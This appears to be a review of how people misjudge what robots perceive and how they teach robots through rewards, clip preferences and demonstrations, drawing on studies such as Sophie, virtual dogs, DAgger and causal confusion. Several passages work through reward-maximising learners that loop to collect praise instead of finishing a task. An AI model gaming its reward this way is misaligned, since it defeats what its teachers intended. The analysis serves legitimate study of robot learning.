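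The figure is hard to apply to everyday life because a man was visibly trying to fool the robot, and few situations would make people think more about deception. In a home, people would more likely make a friendlier error, such as thinking that a robot is being considerate. A robot arm might pause because its software has briefly lost track of a plate, just as its owner is about to reach across for the salt. She thinks it noticed that she wanted to get past. The next evening she reaches across again, confident that it will wait, but it keeps moving.

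This differs from her mistake about the tumbler, and a better camera wouldn't correct it. The arm could detect her hand perfectly and still have no representation of what she intends or expects. She would be safer assuming that the arm responds only to where things are.

Thellman and de Graaf doubt that the usual methods for making robots explain themselves can deal with second-order mistakes. They write that most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, which suits mistakes about what a robot knows of its surroundings. For second-order mistakes they suggest instance-based learning, in which a system stores individual past cases and draws on them later. They base this on a computational study of how five-year-olds go wrong in second-order false-belief tasks. After a wrong answer, a reinforcement-learning model penalised the strategy behind it. An instance-based model added a case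 of a different strategy, and could use an explanation to progress to reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. It is doubtful that this applies to robots, because a model of how a child learns to reason about minds is very different from software that detects what an adult wrongly believes about a machine. Thellman and de Graaf offer the argument as a starting point for discussion and do not test it.

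Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, did you read my mind?*, are trying to give robots some of the missing ability by modelling the mental states of a person working with a robot, with the aim of reducing that person's false beliefs. If such robots become common, some robots will partly know what a person expects and others won't, and people will be no better able to tell which from the outside than they are with a camera.

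### Marking the edge of the view

Thellman and Ziemke mention "white-cane solutions" as something still to try. A white cane lets passers-by know that the person carrying it may not see them, and a robot could carry an equally visible sign of what it can't sense. Wang and colleagues built and tested several signs of this kind for Pepper's field of view, using augmented reality, in which a headset draws virtual objects over the real scene. They compared four designs:

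- **Deeper eye sockets.** The headset sank Pepper's eyeballs into its head until the edges of the sockets cut off everything outside 54.4 degrees. By simple geometry, the centre of each eyeball has to lie about as far back as the socket is wide.
- **Blocks beside the eyes**, like a horse's blinkers.
- **Extended panels**, which ran from the sides of the eyes all the way to the table.
- **Blocks on the table**, which stood where the robot's view ended.

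Forty-one people, mostly in their early twenties, put together a toy aeroplane using parts and tools that lay in front of a Pepper robot. For each item, they had to decide whether the robot could see it. If they thought it could, they asked for the item, and if not, they said they would fetch it themselves. The experimenters never told them whether they were right.

| Sign | Correct judgements | Average time |
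|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Extended panels | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s |

The result without any sign is worse than it looks, because the participants did barely better than somebody who assumed that Pepper could see everything. Such a person would have been right 62.5% of the time, since two of the four items were always in view, one never was, and one was in view half the time. The participants' score is what one would expect if most of them assumed that the robot had a human field of view.

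The signs probably help, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The percentages appear to reflect one judgement per person for each sign, so 95% means 19 people out of 20. With the deeper eye sockets, eight more people out of 41 were right than with no sign. Wang and colleagues tested each result against chance (50%), but did not test the signs directly against the bare robot. Participants also saw the extended panels or the table blocks last, after several minutes with signs that hinted at a limited view, so practice may account for some of the 95%.

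Even with those doubts, the mistakes are informative. The study's headset adds light to the scene but can't hide real objects, so the extended panels looked translucent. Some people took them for beams from Pepper's eyes and concluded that the robot could see whatever the beams fell on, when the panels marked the areas it could not see. The four people who got it wrong with the panels rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average. Designers who add a sign to correct a wrong mental model can replace it with another wrong one that people hold more firmly.

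The blocks on the table puzzled people for a different reason. They stood away from the robot, so some participants needed time to work out how the blocks related to its eyes. One participant held up their own arms to imitate the walls and noticed that the screwdriver had disappeared from view. Wang and colleagues think the eye sockets did well because people could imagine looking out of them. If so, the design relies on people's habit of reasoning from their own eyes, the same habit that leads them to misjudge what a robot sees. A manufacturer could also build the sockets into the robot's head, so people wouldn't need a headset.

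For the table-clearing arm, a projector could draw the edge of the camera's view on the tablecloth. The owner would see that the far end of the table lies outside it, so there is no point in asking for the gravy boat there. If the camera is on the arm's wrist, the line has to move with it. The line shows what the camera covers at that moment, but the software may also store what the camera saw earlier. The arm might therefore reach for a bowl where it stood a minute ago, a situation like Pepper's with the ball behind the blackout curtain.

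The line would not help with the glass tumbler, and might make things worse. The tumbler stands well inside the marked area, so an owner who has learned that the arm sees everything inside the line will conclude that it sees the tumbler.

### Showing what the robot has detected

To catch that error, a display has to show which objects the software has registered. Engineers have built such displays since at least 2007, when Kobayashi and colleagues overlaid a humanoid robot's record of nearby obstacles, and how it was choosing its route, on the real scene. Others have shown people a robot's map of its surroundings and highlighted the areas it treats as important. Wang and colleagues point out that this work makes a robot's perception visible but doesn't address whether people understand the limits of that perception.

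A tablet beside the robot arm's table shows the camera picture with an outline around each thing the software has detected. The plates and jug have outlines, but the tumbler has none, so the owner can learn in one evening that the software misses it, rather than finding out through an accident. When someone pours milk into the glass, an outline appears, and she can correct her rule about glasses before the arm reaches for it. However, she has to notice that an outline is missing, which is harder than noticing one that is there, especially on a crowded table. The display could prompt her to tap anything that lacks an outline.

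Such a display is useful only to the extent that it reflects what the policy uses. Some robots have one program that lists the objects and another that plans movements around the list. In those robots, an outline means that the object is on the list. A vision-language-action model turns the picture directly into movement and may contain no such list. A developer can still run a separate detection program and draw its outlines on the tablet, but these show the owner only what that program has found. The policy may ignore an outlined object, so the display would reassure her without good reason.

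For a robot of that kind, showing where it is about to go may be more useful. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that researchers there and at Bowling Green State University developed. The app draws a mobile robot's destination, planned route and a safety zone over the phone's view of the room. Despite the title, it shows the robot's plans, not what the robot perceives. Fifty-eight people who viewed scenes through the app correctly answered 86.5% of questions about goals, obstacles and safe areas. The university mentions no comparison with people who lacked the app, so it's unclear how much the app contributed to that score.

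A robot's planned route can still reveal a gap in its perception. If the tablet shows the arm's path running through the tumbler, the owner can move the glass or press stop without knowing whether the camera missed it or the policy failed to account for it. This works only if the robot plans far enough ahead to give her time. Some learned policies plan only a second or so of movement at a time, so the arm is nearly at the glass by the time the screen shows the path reaching it.

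## What goes wrong when people teach with rewards and preferences?

Suppose an owner has just stopped her robot arm short of a tumbler and wants to teach it to do better. The maker's app gives her two buttons, a thumbs up that sends the arm a reward of +1 and a thumbs down that sends −1. The arm's learning algorithm uses each number in a specific way, which often differs from what the person pressing the button had in mind, even though the buttons seem self-explanatory to someone who has praised and scolded children and dogs.

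### What the algorithm does with a reward

A reinforcement learner scores an action by the reward that follows it, including reward that comes much later. Later rewards count for less. If the learner expects rewards $f_0, f_1, f_2$ and so on, it values them at

$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81. The learner looks for the policy with the largest total, and only the size and timing of a reward matter to that total.

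A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of this total for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. When an action brings reward $f$ and leads to situation $s'$, the method moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[f + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a reward moves the robot's estimate of an action's value. The algorithm always credits the reward to the action the robot has just taken. Suppose the arm drops a fork, then turns towards the jug, and the owner presses thumbs up to encourage it to pick the jug up. Every estimate is at zero, $\alpha = 0.3$, and thumbs up gives a reward of 1. If her press arrives while the algorithm is still processing the dropped fork, the estimate for dropping the fork rises to 0.3, and the arm becomes more likely to drop forks.

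### Baking a cake with a mouse

People do use rewards this way, even after reading instructions that describe them as feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports on 18 people who taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learner that could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them on one another. People could teach Sophie only through rewards between −1 and +1, which they sent by dragging a mouse. They could click on an object to show what a reward was about, but the algorithm treated these rewards like any others.

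Many teachers used object rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. For eight of them, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object she had last used. In the clearest cases, 15 of the 18 teachers rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf in front of her. Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise, so the reward only made sense as a suggestion.

The teachers also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average, and most people already did so in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt ignored when they punished her, because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to punishment. If every reward had been either +1 or −1, a 70/30 split would average +0.4 per reward, and a learner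 could collect a good deal of reward just by keeping the session going.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. Many teachers had correctly worked out that Sophie learned in stages, as Q-learning does, wandering until she failed and then doing noticeably better after a restart. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects because it didn't seem to work, and they were right. So people can correct a wrong mental model by watching the learner, at least in a simple kitchen. However, these teachers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which is probably higher than most owners would rate theirs, and their extra rewards came late in training, when Q-learning benefits less from them.

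If people want to point things out to a robot, a designer can give them a way to do it. In the next version of the game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, and the right button directed Sophie's attention to an object. If a teacher pointed at something before she acted, she tried to choose an action that involved it. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion paper with the same main title, report that a robot modified to accept guidance learned significantly better on several measures in a second user study. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, argued more broadly for designing robot learners around the way people teach. But part of the gain may have little to do with people's teaching habits. Sophie had between two and seven actions to choose from at any moment, and a hint that ruled out most of them would help a learner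 no matter who gave it.

### A robot that never finishes

Rewards can fail even when the teacher times each one correctly. Suppose the owner wants the arm to put a plate in the tray. She presses thumbs up when it lifts the plate, when it carries the plate over the tray, and when it lets go, which ends the task. If the arm returns the plate to its starting place, she presses thumbs down. Each press is a sensible response to what the arm has just done.

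With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing the task is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.$$

The arm could also lift the plate, carry it over the tray and take it back, over and over. One round is worth $1 + 0.9 - 0.81 = 1.09$, and since each round takes three steps, repeating it for ever is worth

$$\frac{1.09}{1 - 0.9^3} \approx 4.02.$$

An arm that maximises reward will therefore never let go of the plate. The owner sees it hover over the tray and turn back, and may conclude that it hasn't understood. She then presses thumbs up more the next time it gets close, which increases the reward for repeating the loop.

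The outcome depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which the teacher has probably never heard of. In this example, the loop is worth more than finishing only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.81. Sophie's $\gamma$ was 0.75, at which the loop would be worth 2.05 and finishing 2.31. That may be part of the reason only one of the 18 teachers failed to get Sophie to bake a cake, though their rewards followed a less regular pattern than in this example.

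The owner could break the loop by giving a larger reward for the last step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the final reward has to exceed 2.62. At $\gamma = 0.99$, where the arm discounts later rewards much less, it has to be nearly 33, which an app with two buttons can't send. She could also penalize the return more heavily. A penalty of 2.35 would cancel the reward the arm collected on the way out. Few people would think of this, because carrying a plate the wrong way doesn't seem more than twice as bad as carrying it the right way seems good.

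### Praise as a message

Most people create such loops when they teach. For the 2019 article *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, without walking through the garden. In one experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. Thirty-six of them produced at least one loop that would reward a dog for going round in circles. The researchers had also asked which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept, so this count doesn't depend on their own assumption about how much praise offsets a scolding.

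About two fifths of the teachers rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another two fifths praised a dog for any step that kept it on the path, even a step away from the house. A dog could keep earning praise from these teachers by pacing back and forth along the path.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly use rewards to communicate. A treat means "that was right", and the teacher expects the learner to work out what she is trying to teach. They also built learners that read rewards in this way. Such a learner considers every policy $\pi$ the teacher might have in mind (2,592 of them on this small grid) and updates the probability of each one after every response:

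$$P(\pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi).$$

Here a reward is evidence about the teacher, and collecting the same praise twice has no value in itself.

In a later experiment, 180 people each taught one virtual dog, which learned as they taught it, over ten game days. All the types of dog learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated rewards as messages learned to go into the house reliably. The dogs that maximised reward tended to turn back to collect more praise, and their teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. Simulated teachers could train these dogs to do the task by punishing wrong turns and rewarding them only at the door.

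Even so, people may have meant their rewards as incentives rather than messages, and failed to foresee the loop. An early version of the work, described in Ho's 2015 thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gives some support to this view. The dogs in that experiment never acted at random, so their behaviour directly showed what they had learned. Some teachers noticed that the dog was working for treats and lowered the rewards along the way. With one kind of planning dog, 21 of 30 teachers got at least one perfect day, compared with only two of 30 with a dog that assumed every untried action was promising and so kept trying them all. People could apparently switch to incentives when they saw that they needed to.

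This dispute matters less for robot design than for psychology, because an algorithm that adds up people's rewards will go wrong whether they are sending messages or setting incentives badly. Punishments cause a similar problem. According to the conference paper *Punishment*, people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, as long as the offender gets the message, but it would give a reward-maximising robot no reason to change its behaviour. The main doubt about applying these results to robots is that the teachers were looking at pictures of dogs and, in one experiment, children. People might expect less understanding from a robot arm, although Sophie's teachers treated her much as they might treat a pupil.

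### Choosing between two clips

Scoring every step is tiring, and hardly anyone can say whether a grasp deserves 0.6 or 0.8. Developers therefore often show people two short clips of a robot and ask which is better, then have an algorithm search for a reward function that would explain the answers. The algorithm needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the higher total, with more mistakes when the totals are close:

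$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for putting a plate in a tray. The plate starts four steps from the tray. In clip A the arm carries it three steps towards the tray, and in clip B it carries it three steps in the opposite direction. Both clips end before the arm delivers the plate, so both total −3, and the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. But people would choose clip A, because it brings the plate closer to the tray.

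Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. For a clip that starts in $s_0$, collects $R$ and ends in $s_n$,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_n)\big).$$

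From four steps away, the arm can earn at most $10 - 4 = 6$. Both clips have a total reward of $-3$. Clip A ends where the arm can still earn at most 9, so its regret is 0. Clip B ends where the arm can earn at most 3, so its regret is 6. With regret in place of total reward, the formula predicts that 99.8% of people will choose clip A.

To compare the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple driving game with stated gains and losses, then showed them pairs of short clips and asked which they preferred. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate both the total reward and the regret for every clip. Regret predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned under that assumption produced better driving. The result comes from a small grid world where the best possible play is easy to compute, but a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate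 $V^*$ while still learning the rewards.

A wrong assumption about how people judge clips can again produce an arm that never finishes. In a 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues showed that when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it learns roughly how good each step is compared with the best available one and treats that as the reward. Clips of equal length also can't show whether a constant should be added to every step's reward, because adding one raises both totals by the same amount. Adding 3 leaves every comparison between clips A and B unchanged, but each of the arm's steps now earns +2 instead of −1. Delivering the plate from one step away is then worth 12, while hovering beside the tray forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$, is worth 20. Developers can remove the ambiguity by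 including clips that continue past the end of the task, provided the algorithm assigns zero reward to the time afterwards.

When a teacher judges by regret, her mental model of the robot also affects the data. She compares the clip with the best she thinks the arm could do, and she may be wrong about that. If a stiff elbow joint forces the arm to take six steps around the jug and she thinks four would do, she will mark down the best route the arm can take.

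### Change the algorithm or train the teacher

One reply to all this is to build a learner that expects the feedback people give. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is a learning algorithm that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues presented in 2017 in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They argue that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. A clumsy grasp may earn praise in the first week and a sigh in the tenth. In a study with a virtual dog, they found that people's feedback did depend on how the dog had been behaving. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

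$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which is how much better it is to take action $a$ now, and follow the current policy $\pi$ afterwards, than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Positive feedback makes the action more likely in that situation and negative feedback makes it less likely. The algorithm doesn't sum the feedback that comes later, so the owner's thumbs down makes the arm less likely to carry the plate back, however much praise awaits it on the next round.

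COACH still depends on people behaving as it assumes. If a teacher praises every step on the path, including steps in the wrong direction, COACH will reinforce the wrong steps too, and about two fifths of the teachers in the dog experiment did this. The assumption also implies that praise should fade to nothing once the learner does everything right, because it can no longer do better than its own average. Ho and colleagues tested something close to this with a dog that followed a script. After seven game days of perfect performance, teachers still gave about 0.4 out of a possible 1 for the intermediate steps, down from about 0.9 near the start. Praise therefore faded only partway, but this is probably harmless, because extra praise changes little when the robot already chooses the right action every time.

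The opposite approach is to keep the algorithm and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to change how people expressed preferences between clips, aiming not to change what they wanted. They showed people the totals or regrets that the algorithm assumed they were comparing, trained them to choose by one of these measures, or changed the wording of the question. All three had significant effects.

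Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward function, and a developer who knew it wouldn't need to ask for people's preferences. Showing the numbers is useful in practice for training, where people can practise on a game with known rewards before they judge the real robot. The better approach may depend mostly on who is teaching. Training suits a company with paid raters. A new owner of a robot arm is unlikely to sit through a lesson on regret, but would probably read a question such as "Which clip leaves the arm in a better position to finish?"

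### What people would do without the buttons

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that people would teach by scoring or comparing. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens removed that restriction in *Teaching is a Process*, published in August 2026. They showed 34 people six videos of two simple reinforcement learners at early, middle and late stages of training. One learner was a cleaning robot that moved around a grid with dirt and vases on it, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table to a patient. After each video, people wrote down how they would help the robot learn, giving 204 answers in total.

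Some people proposed rewards and penalties. Others wanted to correct a particular movement, demonstrate the task, tell the robot something or let it carry on by itself. Many suggestions didn't involve teaching in the usual sense, such as fitting the arm with a gripping hand, giving the cleaner a sensor that could detect large objects, or removing some of the vases. One person wrote "Give it a goal". Both robots already had a goal, because they were rewarded for reaching the exit or getting the medicine to the target. A reinforcement learner wanders early in training because it hasn't yet learned which actions lead to reward, and an observer can easily mistake this for having no goal.

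Hilpert and colleagues deliberately kept participants in this study from intervening, because teachers who interact with a robot soon adapt to its flaws, and the researchers wanted to know what people would do before that happened. But this also meant that participants could freely suggest a new gripper and never found out whether their advice worked. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, stopped giving object rewards once they saw that these had no effect. The written answers are therefore better evidence of what people would try first than of how they would teach after an hour. All participants had also read a short introduction to robot teaching, which may have suggested some of the methods to them.

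Even so, the answers reveal a problem that a two-button app would not detect. Some people chose to do nothing, either to let the robot explore or because they thought it had mastered the task. Q-learning, as Sophie used it, counts silence as a reward of zero. Suppose the owner has praised her robot arm for lifting plates until its estimated value for that action is 1. She is satisfied and stops pressing the button. If $\alpha = 0.3$ and no other reward follows, the estimate falls to 0.7 after one silent lift, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. She meant that the arm could carry on as it was, but her silence gradually undoes what it learned from her praise. Skipping the update when she gives no feedback would avoid this.

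## What goes wrong when people teach by demonstration?

An owner who tires of rating her robot arm's actions can instead show it what to do. She takes hold of the arm, guides the gripper to a plate, closes it and carries the plate to the tray. A thumbs up can only reward something the arm happened to do, while a demonstration supplies the movement. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) lists among the strengths of demonstrations that people find them intuitive to give and that they work for complex tasks. But demonstrations cover few situations, and the teacher must be able to do the task herself.

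The arm turns her movements into a policy roughly as follows:

1. While she guides it, software records pairs several times a second. Each pair holds a situation (what the camera and joints register) and an action (how the arm moves next).
2. Training fits one policy to the pairs from all her demonstrations. Twenty seconds at ten pairs a second gives 200.
3. When the arm works alone, the policy chooses an action for the current situation, the arm moves, and the movement creates the next situation.

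The pairs contain what she did but not why. A person watching her would fill in the reasons.

### What goes without saying

The simplest program that learns by copying needs no training. It stores each demonstrated situation with its action, finds the stored situation most like the current one and repeats the action stored with it. In *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007) had four people at the University of Hertfordshire teach a robot that used such a program. The robot was a Khepera, a wheeled machine five centimetres across with a gripper arm. It had to lower its arm when somebody shone a light on it and keep the arm raised otherwise. The teachers moved the arm through a computer interface while the robot recorded.

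Two arm positions and two states of the light make only four cases to teach. Every teacher covered the same two cases and left out the other two, although Saunders and colleagues had expected no difficulty.

| Arm | Light | Correct action | Taught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Off | Keep the arm up | By nobody |
| Up | On | Lower the arm | By all four |
| Down | Off | Raise the arm | By all four |
| Down | On | Keep the arm down | By nobody |

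When the teachers tested the robot, it lowered its arm in the light and immediately raised it again, over and over. It had no example for when the arm was down in the light, so it followed the nearest one, which was to raise the arm when it was down in the dark. The other stored example, lowering the arm when it was up in the light, also differed in only one respect. Which one counted as nearer presumably depended on how the software weighed a difference in light against a difference in arm position, which the teachers had no way to know.

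Saunders and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think only of the actions that bring about a result, or they may assume that a learner will stay as it is until something changes. Either habit works with a human pupil. Programming the robot to do nothing whenever no example is close wouldn't reliably fix this, because closeness alone can't separate the cases where it should keep still from those where it should generalise. For example, a dirty plate ten centimetres from any the owner has demonstrated should go in the tray, but a clean plate in the same place, set for a late guest, should stay.

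Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a robot could report gaps in what it has learned, as a compiler flags an incomplete "if-then-else" in a program. Finding the gaps is easy with four cases, but a camera image can vary in more ways than anyone could list.

In Saunders and colleagues' second study, people showed a larger robot how to lay a table for one. Minutes before, they had been told to show each object first, then demonstrate where it went, and to point. Saunders and colleagues describe four of the twelve participants, chosen to illustrate different styles. One told the robot to put the knife "on the right hand side of the plate", naming the object and its position relative to another. Another started with "Put the plate here" and then mostly just named the next object. Three of the four did not clearly follow the instructions.

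The robot in this study didn't learn; a hidden experimenter made it answer "I understand" or "OK" after each object, which gave people little reason to be more explicit. The study therefore shows how people teach a robot that seems to understand, but not whether the details they left out would have mattered to a robot that was learning.

*Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021) suggests that people spell out more when the learner can say what it doesn't know. Ten people taught a simulated robot to build walls from coloured blocks. A researcher played the robot and said things like "I don't know right of" when a teacher used an untaught term. Teachers tested the robot with questions, and one built a blue wall, then scattered the blocks and explained that this was *not* a blue wall. Few people would think to give the Khepera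 a counterexample like that. But the study had no comparison group with a silent robot, and the teachers knew a person was playing the robot.

### Too good an example

The owner demonstrates carefully, gripping each plate squarely, and every plate reaches the tray. Her recordings therefore never show a plate hanging from the gripper by its rim. When the arm works alone and closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the plate ends up hanging that way. The policy was trained on no examples of this, so its next movement is likely to be worse, which leads to a situation even less like the demonstrations.

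Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the teacher visited. The extra cost of using the copy in place of the teacher is then at most

$$T^2\varepsilon.$$

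With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the value of $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10. The square comes from the worst case. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means an average of 0.1 mistakes per run. If all the mistakes fall on the first step, the arm goes wrong immediately in one run out of ten. If it never recovers, it wastes all 100 steps of that run, for an average of 10 wasted steps across all runs.

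Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then tries the task, the teacher supplies the action she would have taken in each situation the *robot* got into, and the algorithm adds those pairs to the old ones and trains again. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most

$$uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant},$$

where $u$ limits how much one wrong action costs if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the first term is 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for plain copying.

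In practice the advantage is smaller than a hundredfold. The constant may be larger than 0.1. The two error rates also measure different things, since DAgger's covers the situations the robot gets into, where the right action is often harder to learn. The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$. Most importantly, $u$ is small only when the teacher can quickly undo a mistake. She can pick up a dropped fork within a few steps. If the arm smashes a tumbler and has to stop for the evening, $u$ can approach $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

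Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where a human supplied the correct steering, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the correct moves. The procedure is awkward for a human teacher, who has to indicate how she would steer while the car goes somewhere else. An owner may find it easier to grab the arm and correct it when it goes wrong. But Baraka and colleagues point out that corrections require the teacher to identify the error accurately, and that depends on her mental model. If she thinks the arm has detected the tumbler, she will see nothing to correct until the serving dish is almost touching the tumbler, so her corrections will all start too late to teach the arm to keep its distance.

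The demonstrator could also teach the robot to recover from a bad grip by starting some demonstrations with a plate half out of the gripper. This takes almost no extra effort, but it looks like bad teaching, and a person who already knows how to straighten a plate would find it odd.

Much current research aims at robots that work out of the box after training on very large collections of recorded data. In a position paper that did not test any teachers, Baraka and colleagues argue that having people demonstrate and robots then learn in isolation is pushing aside work on teaching as an exchange. Large collections may reduce the shortage of recorded recoveries from mistakes, because many operators will make many mistakes. But an owner who records demonstrations to adapt a large model to her own table can still leave out the same things as before. Pre-training might supply some of what she omits,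 such as the rule that an arm should stay down while the light is on. The Khepera had no pre-training, so its failures are a poor guide to how often people would need to teach a modern robot that rule.

### Looking at the wrong thing

A robot can have examples of every situation and still learn the wrong lesson from them. Suppose the table-clearing arm has a small lamp that lights up whenever the gripper is closed, and the lamp is visible to the camera. In a demonstration of 100 steps, the owner keeps the gripper open for 40, closed for 50 and open for the last 10. A policy that closes the gripper when the lamp is on and opens it when the lamp is off would match her actions at 98 of the 100 steps, missing only the moments when she grasps the plate and lets it go. But a robot following this policy would never pick anything up, because the lamp is off at the start and turns on only when the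 gripper closes.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a driving policy that can see the brake light on the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on. Giving a robot more information can therefore make it worse at imitating people. The owner would not suspect the lamp, since she was looking at the plate. Covering the lamp with tape would help. So would DAgger, in which the robot acts and the owner indicates what it should have done. When the arm hovered over a plate with the lamp off, she would indicate that it should close the gripper, and after enough such examples the lamp would predict her actions less well.

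In other cases the robot can't observe the feature that matters. Suppose the owner carries full mugs at 20 centimetres a second and empty ones at 60, but the robot's camera looks from the side and can't see into a mug. A policy that minimises squared error will learn the average speed. If she demonstrates equal numbers of each, it will carry every mug at 40 centimetres a second, which is too fast for full mugs and slower than necessary for empty ones. If she demonstrates more full mugs, the arm will slow down for the empty ones as well. She might conclude that it is getting timid, when it actually slows down because it can't tell full mugs from empty ones.

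*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that robots should address this kind of mismatch by learning which aspects of a scene matter to a person, instead of relying on task demonstrations to reveal them. For the mugs, this would mean giving the arm a way to detect how full a mug is before teaching it speeds. But either the owner has to know that this feature is missing, or the robot has to find out from her. The difference between a full mug and an empty one was so obvious to her during the demonstrations that she had no reason to mention it.

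### Measuring the teacher

Engineers usually measure how well a robot learns. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, proposed measuring how well the person teaches. If $B$ is the set of situations the robot should handle, $R$ the set it can handle after the lesson and $n$ the number of demonstrations, then

$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{efficacy}}{n}.$$

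Two common failures have been traced to teachers misjudging what the robot has learned. Some overestimate it and stop before they have demonstrated all the situations the robot needs to handle. Others underestimate what each demonstration has taught the robot and keep repeating nearly the same one.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small arm through a flat maze. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, which the researchers tested at 140 points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and their median efficiency was 7.6%. The median rose to 13.4% when a display showed, after each demonstration, which starting points now worked and which still failed. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next brought it to 14%, which was not significantly higher. Sena and Howard describe the effect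 of the display as an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is 1.76 times 7.6, so the improvement is 76%. Everyone taught under all three conditions, apparently starting with the one without feedback, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

The second experiment used a full-sized arm and 36 workers at a plant nursery, who taught it to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. One group of nine got no feedback during a lesson. A second saw the robot repeat the task they had just demonstrated. A third saw it attempt the four corner plants and the centre one after every demonstration, and the fourth chose their own tests. Each person taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

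| Feedback | Mean efficiency | Plants not learned | Redundant demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |
| Tests of the teacher's choice | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |

Five fixed tests made teaching about 68% more efficient than the average of the other groups (the paper's 169% is again the ratio, not the increase). Repeats helped people notice when they had demonstrated the wrong plant, and nobody in that group made this mistake. But a robot that can repeat what it has just seen may still fail everywhere else. People who chose their own tests gained little, probably because they didn't know which tests would be informative.

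The group that got five fixed tests had the highest efficiency but also left the most plants unlearned. Nine people taught three sessions each, for a total of 2,700 plants per group, and the robot failed to learn about 31% of them in this group, compared with about 18% in the group with no feedback. This is partly because the tests take time. One attempt takes about 25 seconds, so five take about two minutes, and only about six demonstrations fit into a session. The efficiency measure also favours stopping early. A teacher who covers 23% of the situations with three demonstrations scores about 7.6%, the same as one who covers 91% with twelve, although a nursery would much rather have the second robot. The results are good evidence that each demonstration teaches the robot more when people get informative tests, but they don't show that these people end up with a more capable robot in the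 same time.

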